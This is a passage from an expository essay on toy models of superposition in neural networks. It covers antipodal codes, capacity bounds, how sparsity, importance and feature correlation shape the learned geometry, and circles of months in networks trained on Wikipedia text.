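ReLU can safely discard negative interference only because no feature is ever negative. Features are non-negative because their values are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues did not list non-negativity among their three assumptions about features.

The antipodal code depends on feature values being non-negative. If feature 1 could take the value −0.5, the hidden value would be −0.5, and the network would output 0.5 for feature 2. No other decoder could correct the mistake, because feature 2 at 0.5 produces the same hidden value. The online article *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* lists both positivity and sparsity as ingredients of the trick. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that hidden activations are non-negative combinations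 of a few feature directions.

Superposition does not require non-negative features. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyse a model that allows features of either sign and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so interference of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a feature at full strength stays at 1. They prove that perpendicular directions remove an amount of error proportional to pm. With a cube, very sparse features and more than m³ of them, overlapping directions can remove an amount proportional to pm³. The non-negativity assumption is therefore specific to the ReLU version of the result, but most of the later work relies on that version.

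### Packing directions on a sphere

The formula for L₁ also accounts for some of the geometry. To simplify, Elhage and colleagues assumed that exactly one feature is active, all features are equally important, the bias is zero, and a fixed number of directions have length 1 while the rest have length 0. The first part of L₁ is then constant, and the rest, the sum of ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², depends only on the angles between the directions. Minimising this sum means spreading points over a sphere to reduce a kind of repulsion, which resembles the Thomson problem of arranging electrons.

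The resemblance is loose. Electrons repel one another at any distance, but features stop repelling one another once they are 90 degrees apart, so many arrangements have zero error when one feature is active. In two dimensions, for example, three features can form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees, or two can form an antipodal pair with the third perpendicular to both. Both arrangements have zero error, so the packing argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

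Inputs with several active features do separate the two. With directions of length 1 and zero bias, the expected losses are:

| Feature values when active | Antipodal pair and a separate third feature | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | p²/3 | 3p²/8 + p³/8 |
| Always 1 | 2p² | 3p²/2 + 3p³/2 |

The triangle is worse at every p with uniform values, but better whenever p is below 1/3 with on/off values. The reversal comes from squared error, which penalises one large mistake more than two moderate ones. When two features with the value 1 are active together, an antipodal pair loses both completely, while a triangle returns half of each. The effect is weaker with uniform values, because the smaller of two active features is often close to zero and the pair then loses little.

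Letting the network adjust its lengths and biases changes these losses only by terms of order p³, so the ranking stays the same for very sparse features. Elhage and colleagues left the triangle out of their exact comparison for three features in two dimensions, but wrote elsewhere that it seemed an unsurprising optimum for three equally important and equally sparse features. Whether the triangle is optimal depends on the distribution of values, which they had called an arbitrary choice.

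In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) went further with the case of one active feature. They derived a formula for the loss that holds for any lengths and biases. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero.

| Shape | Length of each direction | Bias |
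|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 |

For the pentagon, a feature triggers a false output from its neighbours only when its value is above about 0.67, and the false output never exceeds 0.14.

A critical point may not have the lowest loss. With six features to store, the pentagon and the hexagon are both critical points, but the pentagon's loss is 0.069 and the hexagon's is 0.048. The proof shows that training could settle or slow down at a regular polygon in two dimensions, but not that it will reach one, or that similar shapes are best in 30 dimensions with several features active.

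### When different inputs look the same

Another weakness of the triangle is that its three directions add up to zero. If all three features are active with the same value, the hidden vector is zero, just as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that spreading directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that the features can be recovered.

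Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same problem with colours. They assign red, green and blue to three directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, has the same hidden vector as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. White and black also share a hidden vector. Limiting each colour to at most two of the three components gives every remaining colour its own hidden vector, but it excludes salmon and white.

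A better decoder could fix some of the toy model's errors but not others. When two features of the triangle are active at 1, the tied readout returns 0.5 for each. A decoder built on the assumption that at most two features are active could recover both values exactly. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both active at 1, they produce the same hidden vector as feature 2 alone at 0.62, so no decoder can recover which features were active.

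Every linear map from n features to fewer dimensions has collisions like these, and sparsity makes them rare without removing them. If p = 0.1, all three features of a triangle are active on one input in a thousand. For on/off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the toy model's own readout, with a suitable bias, can identify the active features without any training. With random Gaussian weights, it very probably succeeds on every input with up to roughly √(m/log n) active features. For some carefully spread sets of directions, it succeeds on most inputs with up to about m/log n active features. In both results, the hidden layer can have far fewer dimensions than there are features.

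### Feature capacity

The fractions in the geometry experiments are values of feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity feature capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and prove that the capacities add up to at most m.

A comment by Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, suggests a short proof that the features' capacities add up to at most m. When all the feature directions are projected onto a line, each feature has a share of the sum of the squared projections. A feature's leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra, is its largest share on any line. Its capacity is its share on the line along its own direction, so capacity can't exceed the leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most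 m.

The familiar fractions follow when a group of features meets this limit and shares its dimensions equally. Each feature then has a capacity equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of features:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

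Once the shapes are known, the fractions follow by arithmetic. But the limit doesn't explain why a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions forms these small groups. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any set of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is achievable, so all 400 features could have a capacity of 0.075. They also analyse a model with squared activations, where sharing dimensions helps only if the features' fourth moment is large enough. In that model, the features that share dimensions form one large group. The small groups must therefore come from something more specific in the ReLU model, its data or its training.

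Capacity also doesn't determine whether a decoder can recover a feature. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both the antipodal code and McGrath's confused code, because capacity depends on the square of each overlap and not on its sign. When only one feature is active, the antipodal code returns it exactly, while the confused code returns half its value and the same amount for the other feature.

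### What the algebra settles

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| A linear network gains nothing by storing extra features | Theorem for independent features |
| With a ReLU, overlap lowers the loss when features are sparse | Follows from an explicit example |
| Less important features must be rarer before sharing pays | Exact for the listed candidates with two features |
| Arrangements change abruptly | True of the listed candidates; across all weights, some changes are smooth |
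| Capacities add up to at most m, and a pentagon gives 2/5 | Follows from the definition |
| Regular polygons are critical points in two dimensions | Proved for four to eight corners with one active feature |
| With 400 features and 30 dimensions, capacities cluster at a few fractions | Experimental |
| Features jump between fractions during training | Experimental |

The trained phase diagram broadly matches the calculated one. Both use the same data distribution, architecture and loss, so the match shows only that the optimiser usually finds the lower-loss arrangement in a very small network.

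## Do the chosen sparsity and importance decide the outcome?

Elhage and colleagues set the axis ranges of their published phase diagrams in their code, with importance running from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. The diagrams show what happens at each combination of feature rarity and relative importance, but not which combination, if any, describes a real network.

For the same reason, the size of the region with superposition means little, because it depends on where the axes end. By the two-feature boundary, a feature with a thousandth of its partner's importance shares a dimension only when p is below about 0.002. The diagram would show much less superposition if it extended to such unequal features, and much more if it extended to features active on one input in a million. Elhage and colleagues think language models have many features this rare, because the models contain information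 about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads). This argument covers only rarity, and the paper lists the importance and sparsity curves of real models among its open questions.

The importance curve also matters when comparing networks of different sizes. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before in the network with 20 features, and 0.9 times as important in the network with 80. The fourth root of 0.7 is 0.915, so the second curve is nearly the first one stretched over four times as many features. The similar results show that the pattern holds when the scale changes if the importance curve is stretched to match. With the original curve, the 21st feature would have had less than a thousandth of the first one's importance,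 and most of the 80 features would hardly have mattered.

### What an importance weight does

The weighted error on a feature with importance I is I(x − x′)², which equals (√I x − √I x′)². Weighting the error by I therefore has the same effect as multiplying both the feature and the network's output for it by √I, then using ordinary squared error. A feature with importance 4 is equivalent to an unweighted feature whose values are twice as large.

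This equivalence is exact for a network whose readout has its own weights. Dividing the feature's encoder weights by √I and multiplying its readout weights and bias by √I converts a network for the weighted problem into one for the rescaled problem. The hidden vector doesn't change, and the feature's output is multiplied by √I, as required, because ReLU(√I z) = √I ReLU(z). Every network for one problem therefore has a counterpart for the other with the same loss.

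The standard model can't make this adjustment because its encoder and readout use the same weights. Suppose two features share one dimension as opposite vectors of length 1, and the second is four times as important as the first. The experimenter could express that difference with an importance weight of 4 or by doubling the second feature's values.

| How feature 2 gets its importance | Loss from dropping feature 1 | Loss from storing both | Sharing is better when |
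|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4, values from 0 to 1 | p/3 − p²/4 | 5p²/6 | p < 0.31 |
| No weight, values from 0 to 2 | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/2 | p < 0.44 |

A network with an untied readout could use either code in either version, so its best loss would be the same in both versions. In the tied model, the two ways of writing "four times as important" give different boundaries.

The equivalence holds in the tied model if features of unequal importance are perpendicular, because one can then stretch the hidden layer along each direction separately. It fails when these features overlap, which is the case the phase diagrams are about. The usual reason for tying the weights is also weaker in that case. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a post explaining the design, argues that the transpose of W is close to the best readout when the feature directions are close to perpendicular, but the two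 directions in an antipodal pair are as far from perpendicular as possible.

### Rare features and unimportant features

Rarity and low importance have different effects. Both reduce the loss from dropping a feature, but only rarity reduces how often the feature interferes with others.

Sparsity and importance affect the outcome differently, as an example with two features and one dimension shows. Let feature 1 have an importance of 1 and be active on half of all inputs. If feature 2 is equally important but active on only 1% of inputs, the loss is 0.0017 when the two are stored in opposite directions and 0.0033 when feature 2 is dropped, so sharing the dimension is better. If feature 2 is instead active on half of all inputs but has an importance of 0.02, the loss is 0.0425 with sharing and 0.0021 with feature 2 dropped, so dropping it is better. In both cases, feature 2's importance times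 its frequency is a fiftieth of feature 1's.

A network can still drop a feature because it is rare, if storing it causes interference even on inputs where it is inactive. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features and two dimensions, setting p to 0.05 for four features and varying it for the fifth. When the fifth feature became more frequent, the other corners of the pentagon moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. A fifth direction forces some of the other four closer together than 90 degrees, so they interfere whenever one of them is active. This interference stays the same as the fifth feature becomes rarer, while the benefit of storing that feature shrinks.

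### Importance that nobody assigns

A language model's loss has no explicit importance weights. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains what the toy model's weights are meant to imitate with the example of an image classifier, where a mistake about whether a dog is present would probably raise the final loss more than a mistake about how dark the background is. The closest counterpart of Iᵢ in a real network is therefore the rise in the final loss caused by a small error in feature i. That rise depends on the later layers, which are training at the same time, so importance in a real network is partly a result of training, whereas in the toy model it is fixed beforehand.

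A feature's importance also varies from one input to the next. The post gives the example of a feature that detects repetition, which might help a language model a great deal in a comedy and very little in a tragedy. To study this, the author trained networks with 20 independent features and ten dimensions, and randomly labeled each input a comedy or a tragedy. Errors on the first ten features counted only in comedies, and errors on the other ten only in tragedies. The author expected features that never mattered at the same time to share dimensions more readily, but three networks trained this way looked much like three trained with fixed importance.

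The post explains that a feature keeps interfering when it is unimportant, because it is still active. Algebra gives a stronger result. The comedy or tragedy label is independent of the features, and the network never receives it, so the label can't affect the reconstruction error. The expected loss on feature i is then

E[Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²] = E[Iᵢ] × E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²]

Only the average importance matters. If the two contexts are equally likely, every weight is halved, which leaves the best solution unchanged.

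By contrast, when the author set the features themselves to zero outside their own context, features from the two groups shared directions and the loss was lower. One can describe these inputs as containing narrower features, such as "repetition in a comedy", each with a fixed importance. The post suggests that a real model might store such features when it can detect the context. Importance would then depend on whether researchers count "repetition" or "repetition in a comedy" as the feature, so they can't measure an importance curve until they settle on a list of features.

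Elhage and colleagues suggest estimating the curves indirectly, from the losses and neuron activity of models trained at different sizes or with different amounts of regularisation. This requires a theory that connects the curves to the loss. If that theory comes from the toy model, the estimates can't independently test it.

### Sparsity as a moment of the distribution

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the combined effect of sparsity and importance in a model with squared activations. The model has to compute a single number,

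y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network squares m hidden values, adds them up and adds a bias. Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature's own contribution, and the second measures interference. The formula depends on the data only through the kurtosis, k. For a feature with mean 0, this is the mean of its fourth power divided by the square of its variance. It is high when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally large. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

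At k = 3, the two sums have equal weight, and the loss is proportional to the squared distance between WᵀW and a table with the importances on its diagonal. Overlap then doesn't lower the loss, as in the linear network. When k is above 3, neglecting a feature adds more to the loss relative to interference, and overlap can lower the loss.

Scherlis and colleagues derive three ranges of importance. A feature whose importance v is above some level λ gets its own dimension, one with v below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing, and features in between share dimensions. The value of λ is set so that the capacities add up to m. The upper limit is (k − 1)/2 times the lower one, so the middle range exists only if k is greater than 3. If k is 3 or less, the best solution needs no sharing, whatever the importances.

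Take a feature that is non-zero with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1. Its mean square is p/3 and its mean fourth power is p/5, so its kurtosis is (p/5)/(p/3)² = 9/(5p). This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Other values give other thresholds:

| Feature value when active | Kurtosis | Above 3 when |
|---|---|---|
| Either −1 or 1 | 1/p | p < 0.33 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 9/(5p) | p < 0.6 |
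| Gaussian with mean 0 | 3/p | p < 1 |

In this model, sparsity encourages sharing because it raises the kurtosis, but other things can raise it too. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is almost never exactly zero, yet its kurtosis is 6, the same as that of the uniform feature with p = 0.3. The two therefore behave the same way in this model.

The width of the middle range also depends on p. For six features in three dimensions, with five at importance 1, the formulas give these limits for the sixth when its active values are uniform. At p = 0.6, it switches directly from getting no dimension to getting a full one as its importance passes 1. At p = 0.1, it shares when its importance is between 0.18 and 2.13, and at p = 0.01, between 0.02 and 2.46. These importance values aren't directly comparable with those in the ReLU diagrams. Here v multiplies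 the feature's contribution to the target, so doubling v quadruples the loss from ignoring the feature, whereas doubling I in the standard model only doubles it.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). In their own model, a feature's capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1 as its importance increased. In the copying model of Elhage and colleagues, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, which suggests antipodal pairs. With six features and three dimensions, a feature stayed in superposition in the copying model even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in Scherlis and colleagues' model.

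The two objectives favour different geometries. In a group of overlapping features that fully uses its dimensions, each feature's capacity is proportional to the square of its direction's length. The quadratic loss favours this proportion anyway, so all the sharing features can belong to one large group. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the rule is more restrictive for the copying model, and that splitting into small groups helps because each group can then have its own scale. The importances and p therefore don't determine the arrangement on their own, since the same settings can produce isolated pairs under one objective and one large group under another.

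### Dropping features that are all alike

A network can drop features even when all of them are equally important. Guo and colleagues trained narrow networks on 10,000 statistically identical features, and the networks dropped some of them. Every feature began training with a random direction of length 1, so the networks had to remove features they already represented. After 30,000 steps, the lengths in a narrow network had split into two groups, one near zero and one of order 1. Nothing in the data distinguished the two groups, so chance in the starting weights or the training samples must have determined which features the network kept.

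The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present even when they dropped some features. As the width increased, the number of stored features rose continuously until it reached 10,000. The team defined the critical width as the smallest width at which the lengths formed a single group.

If an average of 50 features out of 10,000 are active, p is 0.005, which is far inside the region of the two-feature diagram where two equally important features share a dimension. But with so many features, each one receives interference from dozens of others at once, which the diagram doesn't show. The relevant comparison is between the width m and the average number of active features, np.

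In the calculation by Guo and colleagues, dropping a feature adds about 4p/3 to the loss, regardless of the network's width. Storing it adds loss from interference, which grows with the number of other active features and shrinks as the network widens. Each additional stored feature also interferes with all the others. The best network therefore stops adding features before the average loss from storing one equals the loss from dropping it, which doubles the estimated critical width. For feature values between 0 and 2, the constant in front of np × log(1/p) is then 1, so the critical width is about 265 when np = 50. Guo and colleagues treated trained networks with a width of 350 or more as storing every feature, so the formula is roughly right at these settings.

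The loss also scales differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below the critical width, dropped features cause most of the loss, so it grows in proportion to np and depends only weakly on m. Well above that width, interference causes most of the loss, and the average loss per feature is roughly (2/3) × (np²/m) × log(1/p), which falls in proportion to 1/m and grows almost with the square of the number of active features.

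These results rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The cost of dropping a feature | Exact calculation |
| Storing only m perpendicular features is never best when features are rare and independent | Derived: adding one more feature opposite a stored one saves an amount proportional to p and costs one proportional to p² |
| Feature lengths split into two groups in narrow networks | Found by training, then assumed in the theory |
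| The critical width grows as np × log(1/p) | Approximation for 1 ≪ np ≪ m ≪ n, supported by training |
| The shape of the interference distribution | Measured in trained networks |

The approximation is less accurate for the constant in front of the formula. Its simplest form predicts that a wider spread of feature values raises the critical width, but in training a wider spread lowered it. The fuller numerical version of the theory correctly predicted this decrease.

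The theory slightly overestimates the loss because it treats interference as Gaussian. To isolate the stored features, the team trained a variant in which all directions had equal length. The variance of the interference was as low as the geometry allows, but large positive values were rarer than in a Gaussian distribution. Training had therefore arranged the directions to reduce the most harmful interference, the values large enough to get past the negative bias and the ReLU.

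When the features' frequencies differed moderately, narrow networks tended to keep the frequent ones and drop the rare ones. But a reader's comment on Jain's *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (2024) discusses networks that do the reverse, dropping the most frequent (least sparse) of several equally important features. The reader's explanation is that these features need more of a dimension than the others.

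The standard model can favor either frequent or rarer features. Dropping a feature adds its variance, p/3 − p²/4, to the loss, where p is the probability that the feature is active. The variance rises until p reaches 2/3 and then falls, because the bias can supply most of the value of a feature that is nearly always active. Suppose three equally important features compete for one dimension, with one always active and the others active with p = 0.3. Storing the two rarer features as an antipodal pair gives a loss of 0.113. Storing only the always-active feature gives 0.155, and pairing it with a rarer one gives 0.178. In the main example from Guo and colleagues, even the most frequent feature was active on only about 0.5% of inputs, where the variance still rises with p.

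The critical width depends on both the average number of active features and how much that number varies from one input to the next. When Guo and colleagues increased this variation while keeping the average fixed, the critical width rose. The number varies more when features tend to be active together.

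## What changes when features occur together, as words do?

In the standard toy model, the experimenter draws each feature separately, so whether one is active gives no information about the others. But words are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Guo and colleagues varied how much the number of active features changes from one input to the next, but correlation also affects *which* features are active together, and therefore which of them can share a dimension with little interference.

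### Two features that always or never meet

Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of feature sets in which features don't occur independently. In a correlated set, one random draw determines whether all the features are active or all are zero, although their values still vary separately. They compare this to fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear in the same images. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

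The consequences are easy to calculate for two equally important features in one dimension, each active with probability p. The options are the ones compared earlier: keeping one feature, storing the two in opposite directions, or merging them along a single direction, so that both outputs equal the average of the two values. The expected losses, with zero bias for the last two options, are:

| The features are active | Keep one | Opposite directions | Merge |
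|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always together | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 | p/12 |
| Never together | p/3 − p²/4 | 0 | p/3 |

At p = 0.1, opposite directions are the best choice for two independent features but the worst for two that always occur together. For the latter, merging has about a quarter of the loss of either alternative. If two features never occur together, opposite directions reproduce both exactly, however common they are.

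With more dimensions, correlation also determines which features should share one. Suppose two correlated pairs of features are represented in two dimensions, which have room for two antipodal pairs. Placing each feature opposite a member of the other correlated pair gives a loss of 2p²/3, because errors occur only when both pairs are active. Placing each feature opposite its own partner gives a loss of 2p/3, because errors occur whenever either pair is active. At p = 0.1, the second loss is ten times the first. With four independent features, every pairing gives 2p²/3, so the standard data can't show this effect.

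The trained networks fit this arithmetic. According to Elhage and colleagues, networks represent correlated features in perpendicular directions if there is room, in neighbouring directions if there isn't, and as a last resort merge them into their principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. In a larger model with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. In another experiment, a model had to represent three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the directions in each pair moved together until the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA).

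Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are "complementary strategies" that trade off against each other. They based this on a handful of small models, and their sets of correlated features were as artificial as their independent features.

### The same network, trained on Wikipedia

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a study from Imperial College London, keeps the standard network and loss but replaces the synthetic data with data from Wikipedia articles, so the frequencies and correlations come from text that was not written for the experiment. The researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of these articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each input describes a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. It has one coordinate per word, which is 1 if the word appears anywhere in the block and 0 otherwise.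 The loss treats every word as equally important.

The researchers trained on 1,621,198 blocks and kept 180,133 for validation. The total matches the number of possible starting lines in the corpus, so neighbouring blocks share 19 of their 20 lines. Without overlap, the corpus would yield only about 90,000 blocks. If the researchers split the blocks at random, most validation blocks have near-copies in the training data, and the validation scores are weak evidence of how well the network would do on new text. The overlap matters less for the arrangement of the weights, the study's main subject.

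### How interference can carry signal

Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + zᵢ + bᵢ, where zᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ

The interference term zᵢ depends only on the other features, so if the features are independent, it contains no information about xᵢ, whatever the weights are. Under the earlier test for stipulated findings, the experimenter therefore stipulated that interference is pure noise by drawing the features independently.

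Correlated features allow something else. Consider a linear network, and subtract each feature's mean, which the bias can supply. The best WᵀW projects the input onto its first m principal components. If the inputs vary along no more than m directions, this projection leaves every input unchanged, so the readout equals xᵢ exactly and

zᵢ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference is then constructive. It is proportional to the feature's own value and makes up exactly the part of that value that is lost because the feature's direction is too short.

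Suppose 12 features stand for the months, and their values follow a cosine wave around the year that peaks at a random date. These data vary along only two directions. A network with m = 2 can reproduce all 12 values exactly by arranging the months' vectors around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. Five-sixths of the output for June comes from the other eleven months.

Real text varies along far more than m directions, but a limited number account for much of the variation. The interference is then (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ minus a residual, which is the part of the feature that the m components miss. The residual can cause false positives, where the output indicates a word that isn't in the text. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress many of these, so a network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

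Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the constructive solution. A network that relies on filtering needs a direction of length close to 1 for each feature it stores, so storing all n features takes a total squared length of about n. In a projection, the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of WᵀW, which add up to m, the number of dimensions it keeps. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for the projection.

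This argument is only about the size of the weights, not accuracy. When features are independent, projecting onto m dimensions loses the variance of the remaining n − m, and weight decay can't recover it. Small weights are an advantage only if the data are close enough to low rank for the projection to work well.

### When the circle gives way to opposite pairs

The researchers first tested the idea on 12 synthetic features arranged like months. For each input, they chose a point in the year, blurred it slightly, and made each month more likely to be active the closer it was to that point. A linear network always learned the leading principal components, which place the features around a circle. The ReLU network did the same with fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it stored the features in antipodal pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

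The change comes at the expected width, because 12 features need at least six dimensions to form antipodal pairs. Below that width, some features must overlap positively, and it is better if those features occur together. Correlation in the data therefore leads to a circle only when the layer is too narrow for antipodal pairs.

Data correlated in other shapes, a figure of eight and a sphere, gave a similar result. The linear and ReLU networks resembled each other when the layer had two or three dimensions, but differed when it was wider.

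### Clusters and months in the word network

With 200 dimensions, the word network placed related words near each other. Verbs, names and sports terms formed visible groups, and the science words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The grouping was weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored it, as expected from the argument about weight size. The researchers saw the groups in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, but the groups also appeared with two other mapping methods.

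In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months form a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. PCA on the month columns of the raw data also produces a circle, so the shape was in the text before any training. A linear network would have a circle in its weights for mathematical reasons alone. The new result is that a network with a ReLU also keeps the circle.

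The researchers repeated the main results with other data and another architecture. A network trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, arranged the days of the week in a circle. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to list the words that had appeared so far, and it formed clusters and a circle of months. The transformer used a different loss, cross-entropy, and had a hidden layer of 768 dimensions for 16,000 tokens.

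### Linear and non-linear superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* divides superposition into two kinds by the decoder needed to recover a feature. It measures recovery with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the mean. A feature is in *linear superposition* if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can recover it to a stated R². It is in *non-linear superposition* if some decoder reaches that R² but no linear one does. The antipodal code for independent, sparse features is an example of non-linear superposition.

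A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer of the 1,000-dimensional network recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. None of the 12 directions was perpendicular to any other, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

The circle alone can't account for this accuracy, because a block of text can mention almost any combination of months, and nobody could read 12 yes-or-no answers from two coordinates with so little error. The other dimensions must hold much of the information that distinguishes the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) found more of this structure in word embeddings built from Wikipedia text. The first two components of the months formed a circle, with strengths of 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two formed a weaker circle that goes round twice a year, with strengths of 0.88 and 0.76.

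In a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers set the threshold for recovery at 0.5. By that standard, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half the vocabulary, were in neither group.

The figure of 522 is weak evidence for constructive interference. It is smaller than the number of dimensions, so a network could make that many words linearly readable by giving each its own direction, even if the words occurred independently. Any overlap, however slight, also meets the definition, and trained directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. The most frequent words are the most likely to have a dimension nearly to themselves. In this study, the months became close to perpendicular as the layer widened, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern.

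The figure of 4,073 is more relevant to the original claim. Far more words than dimensions passed the threshold, and most of them needed the ReLU. So a model can store more features than it has dimensions even when the features aren't independent. The count depends on the threshold, though, and 0.5 is lenient. A word can also pass because it can be predicted from its neighbours.

### Recognising "Beatles" by its company

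For example, the researchers compared how well the network reconstructed the word "Beatles" in real blocks of text and in an artificial input where it was the only word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on validation text, but close to 0 when each was the only word. In 81% of the validation blocks containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. Under the standard account, by contrast, a feature should be easiest to read when nothing else is active.

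"Christmas" is common enough that the model can partly recover it when it appears alone, with an output of 0.2 where the correct value is 1. Words such as "December" raise that output. If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel because their directions are spread all the way around a circle. This makes sense because a text that mentions every month gives little reason to expect "Christmas". Context helped the model recover the rare word "mbar", a unit of pressure, in every validation block where it appeared, mainly through words such as "barometric".

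Poor performance on an isolated word could partly reflect an unsuitable bias. Blocks of Wikipedia text almost never contain only one vocabulary word, so training sets each bias to suit blocks with many active words. A fairer control would replace the related words with equally common, unrelated ones. But the researchers also found that related words contributed positively to the readout of "Beatles", which an unsuitable bias wouldn't explain.

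Constructive interference also makes it harder to tell what the network has stored. If the network outputs "Beatles" because the band members' surnames are in the input, the output is a good guess based on context, and the network may not have stored the word reliably. It therefore tends to miss the word in an unusual context. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters, so a word's place in a cluster doesn't show that a decoder can recover it. Researchers who find an orderly arrangement of concepts in a language model can't infer from the arrangement alone that the model represents each concept accurately.

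### Where the circle of months comes from

Before the word experiments, researchers had found that the days of the week and the months lie in order around circles inside language models, which was a problem for the standard account. In the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued that superposition gives no reason for such an order, because if overlap is only a side effect of limited space, it shouldn't matter which features overlap.

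Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from the statistics of text. They study word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to what their separate frequencies would give, depends only on the time between them. In a table of these relative rates, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The waves in the leading pair each complete one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other produces a circle. Later pairs complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples to the circle.

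The researchers then deleted every month–month co-occurrence from the statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May, which is usually a verb). Other seasonal words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than "August", and "beach" shows the reverse. When the researchers used number words in place of seasonal ones, the circle didn't appear.

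This makes the circle a robust finding but a less informative one about superposition. Karkada and colleagues obtain it without using a ReLU or assuming that features are sparse. They also match the predicted shapes to the internal representations of large language models. A circle of months in a language model is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the statistics of the calendar, but the circle would appear whether or not the model also used non-linear superposition.

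We also don't know how common such shapes are. One of the researchers who reported the circles commented on Mendel's post that the team had looked at about 2,000 clusters of features in the language model Mistral-7B and found only the days and the months clearly interesting. The researcher acknowledged that the method may have missed other structures, since it relied on people inspecting plots.

### Circles that need no correlation

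Networks can also form circles from data without correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains these circles by distinguishing *presence-coding* features, which record whether something such as the word "cat" is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a latitude.

The researchers trained one network to add whole numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. They trained another to predict the direction from one American city to another, out of eight compass directions. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two occurred together more often than any other two. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities in a map.

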